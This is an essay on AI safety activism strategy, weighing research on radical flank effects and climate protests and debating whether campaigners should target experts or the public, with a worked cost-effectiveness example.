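Movements with little public attention often try to get it through disruption. A confrontational group may help the moderates in its movement by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole cause look extreme. Sociologists call this the *radical flank effect*. Herbert Haines coined the term after studying donations to seven American civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). He found that white donors gave more to moderate organizations as others became more radical. But those years also brought televised police violence and new civil rights laws, which could also have led donors to give more.

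Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect in two experiments with 2,772 people. In the climate experiment, everyone read about two groups. In one version the first group held marches and teach-ins, and in the other its members damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The second group was the same moderate group in both versions. People supported it a little more when the first group was violent (73.2 out of 100) than when it was peaceful (69.3). Their stated willingness to sign its petition or attend its events also rose by about four points.

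The moderates gained support because they seemed less radical by comparison. Making the radicals' demands more extreme, for example by having them call for an end to all fossil fuels within a year, had no such effect. The radicals lost a lot of support because of their tactics. In the other experiment, on animal rights, they lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. Simpson and colleagues warn that reading about the groups one after the other may have sharpened the contrast. In real life, a movement's opponents try to persuade people that the two groups are the same.

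A larger experiment found no benefit to moderates. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, a representative sample of 8,001 French people read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, blocked public transportation or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which people turned against the activists without turning against the cause.

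In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil, which wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organization, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the research in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

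A United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight, so people who started following climate news because of it could have become both more aware of Just Stop Oil and fonder of Friends of the Earth. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies and, if anything, was associated with slightly less, particularly among people who hadn't liked Friends of the Earth to begin with.

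Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* gives preliminary results from a randomized trial. Her team picked 100 real British news articles about disruptive protests, favoring more widely read ones, and gave one each to 2,573 people. Another 649 people read nothing. In the group that read nothing, 13% named the environment as one of the country's top problems, and the share was 13 points higher among those who read an article. Readers' support for three environmental policies was also three points higher, but the share who called themselves environmentalists was five points lower.

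The jump in salience probably exaggerates the lasting effect, because people who have just read about an environmental protest have the environment on their minds. The change in policy support is small but harder to dismiss. The trial is also more realistic than one in which researchers write their own description of a protest, because some of the articles came from hostile newspapers.

A protest group can become well known while few people learn what it wants. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, asked 250 people about the group in July 2023. They found that 83% had heard of it, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Of the Guardian articles that mentioned the group, 19 of 27 stated the demand clearly in April 2022, but only 2 of 34 did in June 2023. By then, journalists were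 focusing on the arrests, the interrupted sports events and politicians' opinions of the protesters. Berglund and colleagues found that the group had no discernible effect on public opinion about climate change or oil licences, though it probably helped make the licences a political issue.

Disruption is not always the best way to get into the news, either. *The power of protest in the media*, by Scheuch, Ortiz and Shreedhar, found that legal climate actions generally received more coverage in Britain than illegal ones, and that the coverage was more favorable. Just Stop Oil was an exception. Energy Monitor quotes the group's spokesman complaining that a march of 90,000 people received little coverage in the same week that two of its members got onto five front pages by throwing orange powder at a snooker match.

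The best evidence that protest can change votes comes from ordinary legal rallies. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the protests that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on April 15, 2009. Places where rain kept people at home cast fewer Republican votes in the 2010 elections than similar places that stayed dry. Since rain on a particular day is close to random, the rallies probably made the difference, perhaps by bringing together local people who then kept organizing. Omar Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent protests led by Black Americans in the 1960s won white votes for the Democrats in nearby counties, while violent protests lost them.

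These results are hard to apply to AI. Nearly everyone in Britain had an opinion on climate change before Just Stop Oil existed, and Friends of the Earth was already well known. Social Change Lab thinks the radical flank effect may work best in large movements, where people can easily tell the radicals from the moderates. Someone like Dana, who has never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI, would be unlikely to view one more favorably because the other is more radical.

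### Insulate Britain

The British group Insulate Britain began blocking motorways in September 2021 to demand that the government insulate the country's homes. After three weeks, 72% of the public opposed the protests, according to a YouGov poll cited by InfluenceWatch. Yet the protests drew attention to a dull subject that few people had argued about before. Energy Monitor reports that British newspapers mentioned insulation twice as often in the months after the protests began.

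The government did not give in. That October it published a heating strategy which, according to Peace News, mostly recycled existing insulation policies. In February 2022 Insulate Britain said in a statement quoted by The London Economic that it had "failed". Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* points out that the opposition Labour Party made insulation one of its main policies in April, and that the government announced a £1 billion insulation program in November. The fund, which pays for disruptive protests, concludes that they work.

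The billion pounds probably owes more to the price of gas than to the protests. The Conversation's *Gas prices* noted during the protests that household energy bills were already about to rise by £139. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, gas became far more expensive, and almost any government would have looked for ways to help people use less of it. Social Change Lab credits the protesters with raising the profile of insulation, which more moderate groups could then use. That seems fair, and civil servants and campaigners may have had a plan ready sooner because of the protests.

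### Missing failures and short deadlines

Activists mostly know about movements that won, and few people now remember the world federalists. After the bombing of Hiroshima, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that only a world government could prevent nuclear war. By 1949 the United World Federalists had nearly 50,000 American members and many supporters in Congress, but the organization shrank after the Korean War began the next year. The movement had famous experts, a mass membership and a frightening new technology to warn about, so any theory of why abolition succeeded should also explain why world federalism failed.

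Simpson and colleagues quote a warning from Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock that findings about radical flanks, the more radical factions within a movement, tend to reflect which cases researchers chose to study. A movement may also turn to radical tactics because its moderates are already winning, which would make the radicals look more useful than they were.

Time is a more serious difficulty for AI activists. The table shows the years between an early warning or campaign and the first major official action. The starting dates are partly arbitrary, and several of these problems took much longer to solve.

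| Case | Start | First major action | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Molina and Rowland's warning, 1974 | American ban on most CFC sprays, 1978 | 4 |
| Biological weapons | Meselson's first objections, 1963 | Nixon's announcement, 1969 | 6 |
| Asteroids | Theory about the dinosaurs, 1980 | NASA's search goal, 1998 | 18 |
| Slave trade | London committee, 1787 | Ban on supplying foreign colonies, 1806 | 19 |

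If Jacob Coxon is right that superintelligent AI could arrive by the end of the decade, even a law passed as quickly as the ban on CFC sprays would barely be in time. That ban covered only one country, and the ozone treaty took another nine years. If AI progress takes several decades, activists have time for a campaign like the abolitionists'. News travels faster now than in 1787, and American voters turned against data centers within about a year. But treaties still have to be negotiated, and China would have to agree to most versions of a pause.

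### What the cases have in common

None of the successful campaigns waited for the public to understand the technical details. Shoppers gave up spray cans without knowing what CFCs did to ozone, and restaurant chains stopped buying eggs from caged hens while most customers thought the hens were fine. Where public support mattered, people could see what the campaigners wanted and roughly why. Just Stop Oil suffered because people couldn't. This is fairly encouraging for AI activists, since "slow down until it is safe" is easier to explain than alignment.

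Several campaigns, including those on biological weapons, asteroids and cage-free eggs, succeeded partly because they demanded little sacrifice. Abolition is the main exception, and it took half a century and an enormous payment to slave owners. Asking an AI company to promise to report accidents is comparable to asking for cage-free eggs. A global halt to frontier training would require a sacrifice closer to that of abolition, and each side would worry about the other cheating, as with the nuclear freeze.

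The campaigns also needed people who could turn concern into a decision, such as Stephen in 1806 and the diplomats in Montreal. Berglund and colleagues cite research on the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements which found that protest rarely changed policy unless the movement already had public opinion and political allies on its side. The nuclear freeze movement had both and still did not win a freeze.

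These campaigns began in different ways, so they do not show which audience to approach first. The abolitionists went to the public and Parliament almost at once, while the ozone campaign began with two chemists and their article. Meselson hardly addressed the public, but he had a friend in the White House, which most activists do not have.

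## Experts first or the public first: the arguments

The disagreement is about whether the next dollar or volunteer should go toward reaching experts or the public. Hardly anyone wants to give up on either audience completely.

Anton Leicht's September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* urged funders and established organizations to keep away from movement-building. The LessWrong post that warned of AI safety becoming a partisan cause also puts policymakers and experts first, though it says some groups may be better suited to addressing the public.

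Holly Elmore of PauseAI's American branch argued for public campaigning in 2023. Social Change Lab did so too in 2025, as did Thane Ruthenis in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy*. Ruthenis agrees with Elmore that activists should try to reach the public but thinks PauseAI began protesting too early.

### Which audience is quicker to persuade

The LessWrong post argues that lobbying officials is the faster route if very capable AI is only a few years away. There are fewer officials to reach than members of the public. *The bottleneck is political will not research*, from July 2026, guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about AI risk. Ten advocates who each met one new policymaker a week could speak to 1,000 of them in two years, but they could not meet even 1% of American voters in that time.

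This comparison leaves out what officials do after the meeting, and it assumes that public opinion moves slowly. But opposition to data centers grew within months in 2026, which weakens the claim that the public always takes too long. People were reacting to buildings they could picture, though, and their general beliefs about AI hardly changed, so the public may still be slow to take up the argument about losing control of AI.

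The LessWrong post adds that most people will care about AI risk only once AI has done serious, visible harm, which may be too late. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that pandemics vary in size, so a smaller one is likely to strike before one that kills almost everyone. An AI catastrophe might come without a smaller one first. The Hugging Face break-in partly answers this worry, because it was a real incident that killed nobody. But most participants in the August focus groups had not heard of it, so a warning event also needs someone to publicize it.

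### Simple slogans and changing policies

Leicht thinks a mass movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, while good AI policy keeps changing. He gives two examples of demands that would already be unworkable: a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, and a rule for any model whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That threshold means less now that developers also improve models by using more computing power after the main training run.

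Leicht also points out that AI campaigners cannot measure their progress, because nobody can observe a fall in the chance of human extinction. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can shift their demands from seat belts to speed limits and show their supporters why. He expects a movement without such a measure to keep making outdated demands or drift towards whatever its members find satisfying.

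Elmore answers that advocates should say what a law should achieve and leave its wording to legislators and specialists. She chose "pause" as a message because it is short and hard to misread. She thinks even clumsy rules might help if they slow companies down, as American environmental reviews slow construction projects. She cites an estimate that federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to finish a review. She wants a global pause because a delay in one country could give companies elsewhere the lead.

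In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes describe the pause as a tool that PauseAI would give up for a better one, but they also say that a movement can't rally behind a hedged list of policies. These positions seem hard to combine. If thousands of people had joined to demand a pause, many would probably see a switch to another policy as a betrayal, as Leicht predicts.

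Leicht's example of a rigid movement, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, is less convincing. He notes that its supporters did not transfer to another cause after the 2016 referendum. But Nigel Farage, one of its leaders, later built a new party around immigration, and it led British polls for much of 2025. Movements can evidently change their demands, though people who want careful policy will not find this example reassuring.

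Leicht also warned that politicians would answer a vague public wish for regulation with measures that do little for safety. The White House accord of September 2026, which no court can enforce, is a plausible example. The organized movement was still tiny at the time, so it is unlikely to be to blame. Arguably, a larger movement with a precise demand would have made it harder to present the accord as an answer.

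### Political polarization

American politicians often cooperate on subjects that voters ignore, such as corn subsidies and copyright. According to the LessWrong post, public campaigning could end this kind of cooperation on AI. If one party adopted AI safety as its cause, its opponents would be harder to win over, and AI laws would reflect the rest of its ideology. Elmore called polarization the biggest risk of her strategy, but she thought AI would become political whatever activists did.

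The outcome of the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 supports her argument. Governments had begun the series at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, with a focus on safety. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement in Paris. Many observers thought the American refusal was partly due to language about diversity and inclusion. No mass movement had caused this political change, and the article's author, who belonged to the AI safety community, admits that many of its members "underestimated the speed and scale" of the change.

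American voters are already somewhat divided along party lines on AI. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October 2026, about three quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In other polling that year, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters backed stricter regulation.

These gaps, of about 25 and 19 points, are smaller than the gap of about 35 points over global warming in 2008. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but AI no longer looks like a nonpartisan issue. Majorities in both parties still support regulation and want the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. The parties differ more on other priorities, with Republicans giving more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment.

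One set of polls can't show whether the gap is growing. Some Republicans' answers may also have reflected their view of President Trump, who had just opposed a slowdown. If voters take their position from their party, as they do on many issues they know little about, his opposition could widen the gap. In 2023, Elmore imagined a disaster in which Trump adopted the slogan "Pause AI" and his opponents rejected it because he had.

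The warnings Trump dismissed in September came largely from company leaders and researchers. This weakens the argument that activists could keep AI out of party politics by avoiding the public, though it doesn't make polarization less harmful. A reader of Transformer objected that a purely left-wing movement will not influence a right-wing administration, and pointed to the many Trump supporters who had joined in opposing Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land.

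### Capture by other causes

Leicht predicts that people with other causes would soon take over a popular AI safety movement. Few people will march over alignment, so organizers would have to recruit those who are angry about jobs, inequality or technology companies. Those causes are easier to explain and would gradually displace AI safety. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm any alliance of this kind. He gave data centers' water use as an example of something the two sides cannot agree on.

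Some organizers want the alliance anyway. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who thinks Congress will legislate on AI one way or another and that the groups that have organized will shape the result. He thinks job losses and surveillance stem from the same problem that worries AI safety specialists, which is that billionaires are building powerful technology and no one can restrain them. At the London march in February, according to Transformer, Fournes told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything", but added that they had all concluded that AI should slow down.

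McCoy's diagnosis covers only part of the problem. A public laboratory with no billionaires could also lose control of an AI system, and a law that broke up the largest companies might leave more companies racing each other.

Events in 2026 gave Leicht's prediction some support. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organizing against data centers that spring, over twice as many as three months earlier. No group concerned with loss of control has a comparable presence, and most promises politicians made after the November elections concerned local buildings or jobs.

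But these residents never belonged to the AI safety movement, so "capture" is not quite the right word. They organized separately and outnumbered it. PauseAI still asks for a pause, and it objected when Transformer called it "anti-AI". If AI safety groups had stayed silent, opponents of data centers would have dominated the politics of AI even more. Leicht instead proposes narrow groups that each represent one constituency, which is close to what the residents created. His model for such groups is Encode, a youth organization that has campaigned on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

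### Protests, hunger strikes and violence

AI protests have multiplied, but most are still small. By July 2025 there were enough for Rachel Shu to plan a monthly roundup (*Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, 2025). An organizer of PauseAI's San Francisco protests wrote in February 2025 that attendance had stayed at about 25 to 40, though the group had spread to more cities. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, gathered at Anthropic's office to demand that each AI company commit to pausing if all the others did.

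Michaël Trazzi, who organized that protest, had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week the year before. A handful of other activists held hunger strikes at the same time in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India. They addressed companies, whereas climate hunger strikers had mostly addressed governments. Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company and that activists have to come back every day and be "actually annoying". Nobody has shown that the strikes changed what any company did.

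Leicht worries that protesters will discredit experts. Most people know nothing about the long debate over AI safety, so the behavior of a few activists may define it for them. He recalls the damage done by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive who donated to AI safety work and was convicted of fraud. A violent act could do more harm, especially if the same donors pay for protests and policy research.

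Ruthenis makes a related argument about first impressions, citing research that suggests persuasion works best the first time, because a failed attempt leaves people with a ready answer to the next one. Someone who first hears about AI risk through a strange protest may dismiss it when a scientist explains it later. In the comments on his post, one of PauseAI's organizers replied that big protests grow only from small ones. Another commenter mentioned the mass protests against a railway station in Stuttgart, which had apparently grown quickly without years of small ones. A third answered that the region already had a strong environmental movement.

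The break-in at Hugging Face partly tested this disagreement. Social Change Lab's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), published by Waging Nonviolence, had argued that movements grow when a trigger event confirms what they have been saying, and that AI had not yet had one. When the break-in became that event, PauseAI could take in hundreds of volunteers because it already existed. But the walkout at OpenAI's office that October was still small.

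The fear of discredit has some basis. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist connected with Stop AI. The man arrested after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, had earlier parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut down AI development.

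Yet the attack on Altman's home had no visible effect on public opinion, which was about the same in Quinnipiac's September poll as in March. It may have made officials less willing to meet campaigners, which no poll would detect. Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction without giving them a political outlet, and that a broader movement would therefore make violence less likely. A single attack is not enough evidence to tell whether a movement restrains people like the attacker or encourages them.

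### The charge of astroturfing

*Astroturfing* means disguising an organized campaign as spontaneous public feeling. Leicht thinks AI safety could lose the public support it already has if people suspect it of astroturfing. He argues that a politician who hears from 5,000 activists is less interested in their votes than in what they reveal about millions of other people. If she learns that a donor paid to recruit them, they reveal much less.

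Leicht's main example is the Senate's vote against the ban on state AI laws. He credits popular opposition voiced by the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and thinks it mattered because nobody could call it manufactured. Governors and attorneys general had their own reasons to oppose the ban, so he may be overstating the public's influence. He also reports that officials in the Trump administration were already tracking who funded AI safety groups and dismissing advice from those they could link to major donors.

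Critics can cite some facts to support such an accusation. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI's own YouTube videos had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video by a creator ControlAI paid had 1.6 million. The investor Marc Andreessen has complained of propaganda funded by "unaccountable dark money", although his own firm helped fund a large super PAC.

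Paying for a video is advertising, and it becomes astroturfing only if the sponsor conceals its role. A viewer who then writes to her senator is a real constituent with a sincere opinion. Leicht argues that the senator may still discount her letter, and activists can't prevent that by being honest.

Opposition to data centers made the charge harder to sustain in 2026, because a donor might pay for a rally but could hardly have faked the results of 41 ballot measures. Groups concerned with loss of control remained more open to the charge, because they still have few members and some large donors.

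### What insiders can deliver

The strongest evidence against relying on insiders is that others undid or delayed much of their work, including Biden's executive order and parts of the EU's AI Act. Social Change Lab concluded that movements could pressure companies and governments in ways insiders had not managed to. But public support does not guarantee a lasting law either, as climate campaigners learned when Republicans repealed much of the 2022 climate law. California's SB 53, which drew a good deal on expert advice, is still in force.

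Ruthenis thinks it isn't worth trying to persuade insiders any further. He argued that by early 2025 almost every AI researcher who cared about the danger had taken a side, and that the people running the American government would not change their minds without an enormous catastrophe. A commenter replied that researchers constantly revise their views as the systems change. The estimate that most top policymakers have never had a serious conversation about AI risk also suggests that advocates have hardly begun trying to persuade officials outside Washington.

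Incentives probably hold back people inside the companies more than a lack of information does. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) claims that many people who joined AI companies to make AI safer already consider the race unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on AGI. But they have salaries and colleagues they don't want to lose, and a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its competitors. Daniel Filan of METR, an organization that tests AI models, remarked that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something had gone wrong.

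*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* goes further and blames the warnings themselves. It argues that those who feared superintelligence persuaded talented people that it was possible and immensely powerful, and so inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories. Transformer names *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as part of OpenAI's motivation. The book was also a bestseller, so the argument applies to publicity as much as to private persuasion.

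Company staff can still influence their employers when they act together. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after its workers protested. OpenAI employees had a similar success over Greg Brockman's planned donation. When staff already agree with activists, helping them act may achieve more than sending them another argument.

By September 2026 some company leaders were calling for a slowdown. This counts against Ruthenis's view that insiders cannot be persuaded, although Dario Amodei had warned about AI's dangers for years and mainly changed what he asked for. Trump's refusal shows that winning over experts can only achieve so much.

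### Voters as political cover

A politician may accept what experts tell her and still do nothing. Da Rui and Fournes describe a conference that PauseAI held at the European Parliament in February 2026, where the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. They think such politicians need voters who will defend them when companies lobby against a bill. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that politicians judge a movement by how respectable, united, numerous and committed it looks. A poorly argued letter from a voter can therefore still help by showing commitment.

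Bricmont was speaking at PauseAI's own event, and asking for more public support is a polite way to avoid making a commitment. Da Rui and Fournes were also writing to raise money, since the group's funds were due to run out in October 2026. Still, their account fits research suggesting that politicians respond more to voters on salient issues.

The LessWrong post replies that officials have other reasons to act on distant risks, such as avoiding future scandals and protecting national power. It cites American export controls on advanced chips, which the government imposed without popular demand. But those controls served the government's aim of staying ahead of China. Officials who think a slowdown would lose that lead have a reason to resist it, so they are more likely to need pressure from voters.

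### Who tells the story

Elmore warned in 2023 that if AI safety specialists avoided the public, AI companies and politicians would explain AI to people instead. She also thought that people would become less willing to accept a pause once they relied on AI every day. The second prediction is hard to judge so far, because use of AI has grown alongside support for slowing its development.

Companies did not control public discussion of AI in 2026. Much of it came from opponents of data centers, and participants in focus groups run by Engagious disbelieved many of the industry's promises. Specialists who stay silent now seem more likely to leave the subject to other critics, whose demands may have little to do with losing control of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who for years treated persuading the public as a distraction, have turned to public outreach. Others have been slow to change.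 *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* complains that almost no major AI safety organization has tried to build coalitions.

### The right to know

One argument for addressing the public is that people are entitled to know if a company exposes them to a serious danger without their consent. This argument holds even if addressing the public turns out to be ineffective. A 1986 American law already applies the principle to factories by giving residents the right to find out which hazardous chemicals are stored nearby. In 2023, AI specialists' median estimate of the risk was 5%. The owners of a chemical plant with that chance of killing its neighbors could hardly justify keeping quiet on the grounds that the neighbors might misunderstand.

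John Sherman angrily made this argument to Leicht, speaking as a father who had not agreed to let a small group in San Francisco decide what he should know about a threat to his children. Leicht replied that he welcomed democratic engagement and opposed only deliberately manufacturing it. The distinction is fair but small in practice, because people rarely find out about a technical danger unless somebody organizes to tell them.

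The right to know supports less than some campaigners want. It obliges people who know about the danger to describe it honestly, including how much experts disagree, and the companies creating the danger have the heaviest duty. It doesn't oblige anyone to recruit a movement, and it doesn't justify exaggeration. It also gives little guidance on how to spend a budget, since an organization could publish a clear, accurate explanation for everyone and still devote most of its staff to lobbying.

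### How much voters need to understand

Both sides tend to assume that people must understand AI before they can do anything useful about it. Leicht doubts that a mass movement could follow the policy debate closely enough to help. Ruthenis, who wants to reach the public, thinks campaigners must inform people before organizing protests.

Previous movements suggest that this standard is too high, since shoppers gave up spray cans without learning any chemistry. How much people need to know depends on what they are asked to do. Dana could reasonably tell her senator that companies should not test their own products without outside checks, just as she might about medicines or aircraft. But she couldn't judge whether a bill's definition of a frontier model was too narrow, and a short campaign wouldn't teach her how.

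A public campaign also needs experts. If the senator passed a law that sounded strict but did nothing, Dana would need somebody she trusted to tell her so. But Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote Social Change Lab's report *AI is on the march*, thinks specialists underestimate people's ability to follow complex topics. The deliberative forums partly support her view, though their participants had far more time and help than voters normally get.

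### Whether experts agree enough to follow

Putting experts first makes sense only if they would give officials roughly the same advice, and they disagree about the size of the danger. An official who consulted two eminent researchers could hear from one that superintelligence will probably kill everyone and from the other that the idea is a distraction. She might then choose the expert whose advice was easier to carry out. This disagreement creates the same difficulty for campaigners who address the public.

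Experts can disagree about the danger and still agree about a policy. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and another at 1%, and both think independent safety tests would halve it. The tests would then remove ten percentage points of risk by the first expert's estimate and half a point by the second's. Even half a point, or one chance in 200, would justify a good deal of testing. A global halt to frontier training would be a far greater sacrifice, and probably only the first expert would think it justified.

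Expert agreement therefore supports testing and incident reporting more strongly than it supports a pause. The September 2026 calls for a slowdown may have narrowed this difference, since people who build frontier models now support going slower. But a slowdown can mean anything from a few extra months of testing to an international treaty, and the leaders who endorsed one had not agreed on which they meant.

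## How an activist group can divide its effort

An activist group can plan its staff's next month without settling whether the public or experts matter more. It can compare what the next hour or dollar would add if spent on each activity, which economists call thinking at the margin. For example, a group that believes in public pressure, but has advertised heavily and never met an official, might gain more from ten meetings with officials than from another round of advertising.

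### Three audiences compared

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, often compare causes by three tests. *Scale* is how much good success would do, *neglectedness* is how little effort already goes into the cause, and *tractability* is how much progress more effort would bring. In August 2026 one writer applied these tests to three audiences for AI safety messages:

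| Audience | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | High, but mostly through policymakers | High | Uncertain |
| Policymakers and regulators | High and direct | Medium | Medium to high, for groups that can get meetings |
| Staff at AI companies | Very high per person | Low | Low, because they already know the arguments |

The writer described these ratings as judgement calls and tentatively concluded that the public was the most underrated audience. Few groups run evidence-based public campaigns, and people's attitudes can change. The argument is weakest on whether changed attitudes lead to changed policy, which nobody has measured well.

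A group can't use ratings like these to decide how to spend its next month, because nobody can say whether "high" and "uncertain" beat "medium" and "medium to high". Neglect by itself is also a weak reason to choose an audience. For example, a group has no reason to lobby the coast guard about AI just because almost nobody else does.

The rating for the public also depends on whose spending is counted. AI safety groups spend little on public campaigns, but super PACs and opponents of data centers campaigned heavily in 2026. Campaigners are therefore not neglecting AI as a subject, though they may be neglecting the argument about losing control of it.

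Policymakers differ just as much among themselves. In Washington, activists compete with well-funded companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both spent more on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than in any previous quarter, with Anthropic spending $1.6 million. Other institutions have hardly heard from anyone. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the July 2026 post about influential policymakers, the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, writes that colleagues often described an institution as "already covered", which could mean only that one person had given one talk there in 2023.

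The low rating for company staff is based on the assumption that activists would only inform them. The CeSIA post suggests asking them to act instead, for example by signing public statements or objecting on the record when their company weakens a safety promise.

### A worked example

Suppose a group has four staff and about $60,000 for one month, and wants a state legislature to require independent safety tests of AI models. It can spend the month on a public campaign or on briefing legislators. Two sums estimate how many votes each choice would change:

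*public campaign = people reached × share whose view changes × share of those who act × votes changed per action*

*briefings = meetings held × chance of changing a decision × importance of the decision*

In the table, an importance of 1 means the importance of one ordinary vote. The numbers are invented, although the cost of reaching people has some basis in real prices. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's plan for stopping artificial superintelligence (ASI), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour put the average price of YouTube advertising at about $9 per thousand views. They think people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. At that price, showing a message seven times to a million people costs $63,000.

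| Invented figures | Ordinary month | High salience | Vote in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Share whose view changes | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of those who act | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Votes changed per action | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Votes changed by the campaign** | **0.2** | **0.8** | **0.05** |
| Meetings held | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of changing a decision | 2% | 3% | 2% |
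| Importance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Votes changed by the briefings** | **0.4** | **0.6** | **0.2** |

In an ordinary month, the campaign changes 10,000 people's views, and 200 of them call a legislator. If one call in 1,000 changes a vote and a briefing has a 2% chance of success, briefings are twice as effective as the campaign. The two are equally effective if one call in 500 changes a vote, or if a briefing's chance of success is only 1%.

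Doubling any number in a product doubles the result, but some of the inputs are more uncertain than others. The group can count the people who see its advertisements and estimate fairly well how many call. But it may not know whether a call has a one in 100 or a one in 10,000 chance of changing a vote, and the break-even point lies within that range. The answer therefore depends mainly on how legislators respond to their constituents, which activists seldom measure. The chance that a briefing changes a decision is nearly as uncertain.

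Higher salience helps both options, since a legislator who expects voters to remember AI will also listen more carefully to a briefing. It helps the campaign more here because more people call and each call has more influence. If the legislature votes in ten days, the group has no time to show most people its message seven times, but it can still brief ten committee members. An incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face might cause both high salience and a short deadline. In that case, combining the last two columns gives 0.2 votes for the campaign and 0.3 for the briefings, so briefings are again the better option.

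A person's importance can outweigh everything else. A committee chair who decides whether the bill gets a hearing might be worth ten ordinary votes. If one meeting with her had the same 2% chance of success, it would be worth as much as the whole public campaign in an ordinary month.

The two activities can also strengthen each other. Suppose the group had $120,000, and a briefing's chance of success rose from 2% to 4% if constituents called beforehand. Splitting the money between calls and briefings would change one vote on average (0.2 from the calls and 0.8 from the briefings), while spending it all on 40 briefings would change 0.8. A group that has done only one of the two may therefore gain most by starting the other.

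These sums leave out lasting effects. Some of the 200 callers will call again next year, and a legislator may tell a colleague about a briefing. The sums also leave out the votes that an offensive advertisement or a badly prepared briefing could lose.

### Whether messages from constituents move legislators

A few experiments have estimated the number that matters most in the example. Daniel Bergan (2009) worked with a campaign for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire, which sent emails from supporters to randomly chosen legislators. Those legislators were considerably more likely to support the smoke-free workplace bill in key votes. In Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly assigned state legislators to receive phone calls from constituents who supported a law against school bullying. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. If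 each legislator received 50 calls, a number invented for illustration, about one vote changed for every 400 calls.

Calls about AI would probably achieve less than the calls about bullying did, especially in Congress. State legislators hear from far fewer people than members of Congress do, and no rich industry was lobbying against action on bullying.

Legislators may respond to evidence of what their voters want even if no constituents call them. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexicans about a proposed tax rebate and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. An AI activist group could copy this by paying for a good poll in a committee chair's district. This tactic would suit requests that are already popular, and politicians who misjudge their voters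 would learn the most from it.

Members of the Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI, estimated in May 2026 that more than 10,000 emails from constituents had led directly to five to ten British lawmakers signing ControlAI's statement, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. About half of the lawmakers who met ControlAI's staff signed afterwards, so a meeting produced roughly as many signatures as 500 to 1,000 emails.

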